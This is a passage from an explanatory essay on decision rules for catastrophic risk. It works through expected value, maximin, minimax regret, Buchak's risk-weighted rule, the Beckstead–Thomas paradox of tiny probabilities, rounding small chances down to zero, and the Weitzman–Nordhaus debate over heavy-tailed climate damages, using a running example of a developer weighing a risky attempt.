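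The theorem doesn't settle how bad ruin is. Someone who dreads a miss can give it a very low utility, and the method from the holiday example includes that dread in L. An L of 3 means the person considers making no attempt equal to a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of a miss. If they accept the four conditions and then give the miss extra weight on top of L, they count the same dread twice.

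A common objection is that an average is a poor guide to a single attempt. The developer who aims for the wide target will end up with either 0.5 or −3, not the average of 0.15. Over a thousand independent attempts, the average would probably be close to 0.15, but a ruinous miss may leave nobody to make the remaining attempts. At a 10% risk each time, the chance of getting through 20 attempts without a miss is about 12%.

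This objection is weaker than it looks. The theorem applies to single choices and doesn't rely on repetition. If a miss would prevent worthwhile later attempts, L should include their value and may then be well above 3. That could reverse the choice without changing the rule.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin requires no probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody can estimate them. It is most attractive when the worst outcome is intolerable and the safe option is already good. The philosopher John Rawls defended using it in conditions like these to choose the basic rules of a society.

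As a general rule, maximin would forbid almost everything. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of someone with a dull job in New York who is offered a much better one in Chicago. Taking it means flying there, and the plane could crash, so a follower of maximin has to stay. In the worked example, the developer would have to refuse the wide target even if the chance of missing were one in a billion and a miss did almost no harm.

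Maximin isn't reliably cautious either. Suppose that without the attempt, there is a one in a trillion chance of ending at −4, and that making the attempt would remove that chance. The worst outcome of an attempt is still −3, so a follower of maximin should now go ahead, even with the narrow target. The recommendation depends on which remote disasters people think of.

Minimax regret takes account of what people lose by not trying, so it permits an attempt at the wide target when L is below 1. But it also ignores probabilities, so with L at 3 it would rule out an attempt even if the chance of missing the wide target fell from 10% to one in a million.

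Adding an option that nobody would take can also change the choice. When L is 0.8, the largest regret is 0.8 for the wide target and 1 for making no attempt, so the developer should aim for the wide target. Suppose the developer also has a plan worth 0.3 if both attempts would miss and −0.5 otherwise. The wide target's largest regret rises to 1.1, while the largest regret for making no attempt stays at 1, so the developer should now make no attempt. Nobody would choose the new plan itself, because its largest regret is 1.5.

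### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Buchak's rule is a more moderate way to give ruin extra weight. When r(p) is p², the wide target's 10% chance of a miss gets a weight of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. A rare disaster gets a weight just under double its probability, so someone with this attitude treats it roughly as if it were twice as bad. The wide target scores below zero for anyone whose r(p) is p raised to a power above about 1.46.

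The rule is attractive mainly because it separates how good outcomes are from how much risk a person will accept. Two people could agree that a miss is three times as bad as the best outcome is good, and one could still reasonably be more careful. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the rule the best-defended alternative to the standard account, in which all risk aversion has to come from the shape of the utility scale.

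The main objection to the rule is that it violates independence. Suppose a developer can choose between a guaranteed good-enough outcome worth 0.5 and a 70% chance of the best outcome, worth 1, with nothing otherwise. If r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0.7² = 0.49, so the developer chooses the guaranteed outcome.

Suppose someone tosses a coin first. On heads the developer gets the best outcome, and on tails the developer faces the same choice as before. A plan to take the certain outcome on tails scores 0.5 + 0.5² × 0.5, or 0.625. A plan to gamble on tails has an 85% chance of the best outcome, so it scores 0.85², or about 0.72. The developer therefore plans to gamble before the toss, but prefers the certain outcome if the coin lands tails.

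A defender can reply that people may care about the spread of the whole gamble, so the best response to tails may depend on whether heads was ever possible. That explains the preference, but a developer who expects to abandon the plan still has to bind themselves to it in advance or settle for a worse one.

In practice the two approaches may be hard to tell apart. An analyst who used the holiday method on someone with this attitude would infer a miss cost of about 6.5 instead of 3, and would value the good-enough outcome at 0.71 instead of 0.5. With those figures, the wide target has an expected value of −0.01, so the analyst would also narrowly advise against trying.

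### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Expected value has a different problem when the stakes are extreme. Suppose an attempt that is otherwise worth 0.15 has a one in a billion chance of creating a paradise worth ten billion and a two in a billion chance of creating a hell worth minus ten billion. These remote outcomes add 10 and subtract 20, so the developer should not try. If the two probabilities were swapped, the developer should go ahead. The decision depends almost entirely on which probability is larger, and nobody could measure such a small difference.

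Beckstead and Thomas show that this is hard to avoid. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to exchange that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

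Every theory of how to value gambles has to respond in one of three ways:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough.
- A timid theory permits refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

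Expected value is reckless if there is no limit on how good things can get. In the story, each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone maximizing expected years would accept every trade. If value has an upper limit, expected value is timid instead, because at some point a larger prize adds almost nothing. Buchak's rule is also reckless when value is unlimited, even with an extreme aversion to risk. When r(p) is p², a one in a trillion chance gets a weight of one in 10^24, but a large enough prize still makes up for that. Maximin is so timid that someone following it would refuse the devil's first offer.

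Timidity, or refusing a much larger payoff because it is slightly less likely, has surprising consequences. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to change the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time but malfunctions 1% of the time and saves 999. A further change would raise the usual number to 100,000 and lower the number saved in a malfunction to 998. Each change looks like a great improvement. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who would rather keep the original machine has to reject one of the improvements along the way or give up transitivity.

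The same three responses apply to ruin. A theory is negatively reckless if it implies that many years of suffering for certain are better than an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more. A developer with this view might accept a large and certain loss to avoid a one in a trillion chance of a bad enough miss. Capping how bad a miss can be, which is a form of negative timidity, would prevent this. But Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of misery become less bad as they accumulate, and they think their arguments are especially strong against negative timidity.

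### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. In the modern version, people ignore every outcome whose probability falls below a set threshold and maximise expected value over the rest.

One test of expected value is the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, although the player will probably win $4 or less. A player who ignores chances below one in 10^30 counts only outcomes of up to 99 tosses and values the game at $99.

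*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, sets out several objections to ignoring very small chances. One comes from the philosopher Richard Chappell. In his example, an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth, and a billion people can each fire a moderately expensive missile with an independent one in a billion chance of diverting it. The chance that at least one missile works is about 63% if everyone fires, but nobody fires if everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million.

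Rounding small probabilities down to zero also makes people unable to choose sensibly between options below the threshold. Suppose someone is offered a choice of two free missile launchers, one with a one in a billion chance of success and the other with half that chance. They should prefer the first, but if they have rounded both chances to zero, they have no reason to. They could use the original probabilities to break the tie, but then it's unclear why they should ignore those probabilities when deciding whether to fire at all.

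Any particular threshold also looks arbitrary. Someone who prefers a 0.5 chance of success to a 0.49 chance, and a one in 100,000 chance to a one in 200,000 chance, would suddenly stop caring about such differences below the threshold. The result can also depend on how finely people describe outcomes. Ten years of happy life may have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go is extremely unlikely.

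Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix for the last problem. People can rank the outcomes by value and ignore the best and worst ends, where the chance of doing at least that well or that badly is below the threshold, except to break ties. This method doesn't depend on how finely people divide up the outcomes, but Beckstead and Thomas think it leads to an especially implausible form of timidity.

Rethink Priorities defends rounding small probabilities down to zero only when the evidence is too poor to support a definite number. A player at a well-run casino knows that any given number on an American roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of coming up. But if a mugger promises to pay a billion dollars tomorrow for a wallet containing $1, the victim's evidence can't distinguish a one in a billion chance of payment from a much smaller one, so the victim may ignore it. The chances in the missile case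 are known, so people should count them.

This version avoids the worst results, but its threshold depends on what people know. For a new technology, most estimates of remote outcomes are more like the mugger's promise than the odds on a roulette wheel.

Rounding down removes remote disasters as well as remote utopias, so it doesn't by itself favour caution. Suppose a miss means a loss of 0.25, which makes the narrow target the better choice, with an expected value of 0.50. If that target also carries a one in a billion risk of a disaster worth −1 billion, its expected value falls to −0.50, and the developer should choose the wide target. A developer who ignores chances below one in 100 million would go back to the narrow one. Rounding down would favour caution only if people applied it to good outcomes alone, and the objections to large gambles on tiny chances give no reason to do that.

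### Weitzman on catastrophes with no known limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that people should take an extreme disaster more seriously when poor evidence makes its probability more uncertain.

His model has a present and a future about two centuries away. People's welfare depends on their consumption after climate damage, and each extra unit matters more as consumption falls towards zero. If future growth followed a bell curve and people knew its spread exactly, extreme collapses would be too rare to matter much. But people have to estimate the spread from limited evidence, and allowing for that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a heavy-tailed t distribution.

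In Weitzman's dismal theorem, as possible collapses in consumption get worse, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster than the probability of the collapse falls. The expected benefit of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite. More evidence makes the tails of the probability distribution thinner but never removes the problem, because there is no record of disasters outside all past experience.

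With the t distribution used earlier, the expected loss can grow without limit. An error of more than 20 spreads is about an eighth as likely as one of more than ten. If each further spread doubles the loss, the loss at 20 spreads is about 1,000 times the loss at ten, so the rarer error adds over 100 times as much to the expected loss. This can't happen in the aim-point model, where every result beyond the edge brings the same loss, L.

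Weitzman makes the sum finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends. He sets that level by how much people would pay to make that outcome less likely. Estimates of what people pay to avoid their own deaths put the value of a life at very roughly 100 times yearly consumption per person, and he presumes the figure for civilisation is much higher. The table uses his formula to show what share of their consumption people should give up to remove a 0.5% chance that civilisation ends.

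| Value of civilisation, per person, as a multiple of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman gives the middle figure himself. Nobody knows which row is right, so a cost-benefit analysis can depend more on this guess than on the discount rate, which economists had spent years debating.

He thought climate change was a serious case of this kind. Using published studies, he made what he called "unbelievably crude" estimates that doubling greenhouse gases has a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of causing more than 20°C. He objected to analysts treating such probabilities as zero just because they are small and imprecise. He admitted he didn't know how much extra caution the theorem justifies.

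### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought the theorem relied on very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines a $10 trillion project to deflect an asteroid that might end all consumption. With the kind of utility function that Weitzman used, and no minimum level of consumption, society should pay for the project however small the chance of a collision, even if it were one in 10^1,000,000. He thinks real societies accept tiny risks of complete ruin when preventing them would be extremely expensive.

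Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this criticism. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he points out that Nordhaus used the same kind of function in his climate models. If the function gives absurd results in extreme cases, those models also rest on an assumption that economists can't justify in such cases. Limiting the damage removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the limit is.

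Nordhaus also replies with evidence. In a simplified version of the model, he shows that the expected benefit becomes infinite only if a measure of people's aversion to risk exceeds the tail's exponent by more than 1. A higher exponent means a thinner tail. He examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 50% occurred in about 1% of cases, and the exponent was about 4.2 for the full set of economic disasters. The lowest of his other estimates was about 2.3. Even with that exponent, the expected benefit would be infinite only if risk aversion were above 3.3, and Weitzman's examples use 2.

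These disasters were national, so other countries could still trade with the victims and send aid. A collapse of the whole world's economy might have a different tail, so the data don't rule out Weitzman's case. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, report that later research has reduced the uncertainty about extreme warming, but conclude that nobody has established whether the resulting distribution of consumption has a thin or a heavy tail.

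Nordhaus also notes that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, the harm from them would be the same under every policy and would not affect the choice. The choice is harder when every option has a heavy tail. Weitzman asked how to weigh the dangers of unchecked warming against those of proposed remedies such as climate engineering. If both expected losses are infinite, expected value can't rank the two options, and a demand for caution doesn't show which one is more cautious.

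Nordhaus's *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. His earlier draft contains a practical check, including rarer and rarer events to see whether the best policy stops changing much. Suppose planners consider only once-a-century earthquakes and decide to keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. If including rarer earthquakes barely changes that distance, they can trust the answer. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the rarest earthquakes are determining the policy.

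A developer can do the same with the aim-point model. With heavy-tailed errors and a fixed loss of 9 per miss, the best margin hardly changes if the developer leaves out errors of more than ten spreads. If the loss instead doubled with each spread beyond the edge, the best aim would keep falling as the developer included larger errors, until no attempt was worth making. The developer would then need separate evidence of how bad a miss could get before using any of these calculations to justify going ahead.
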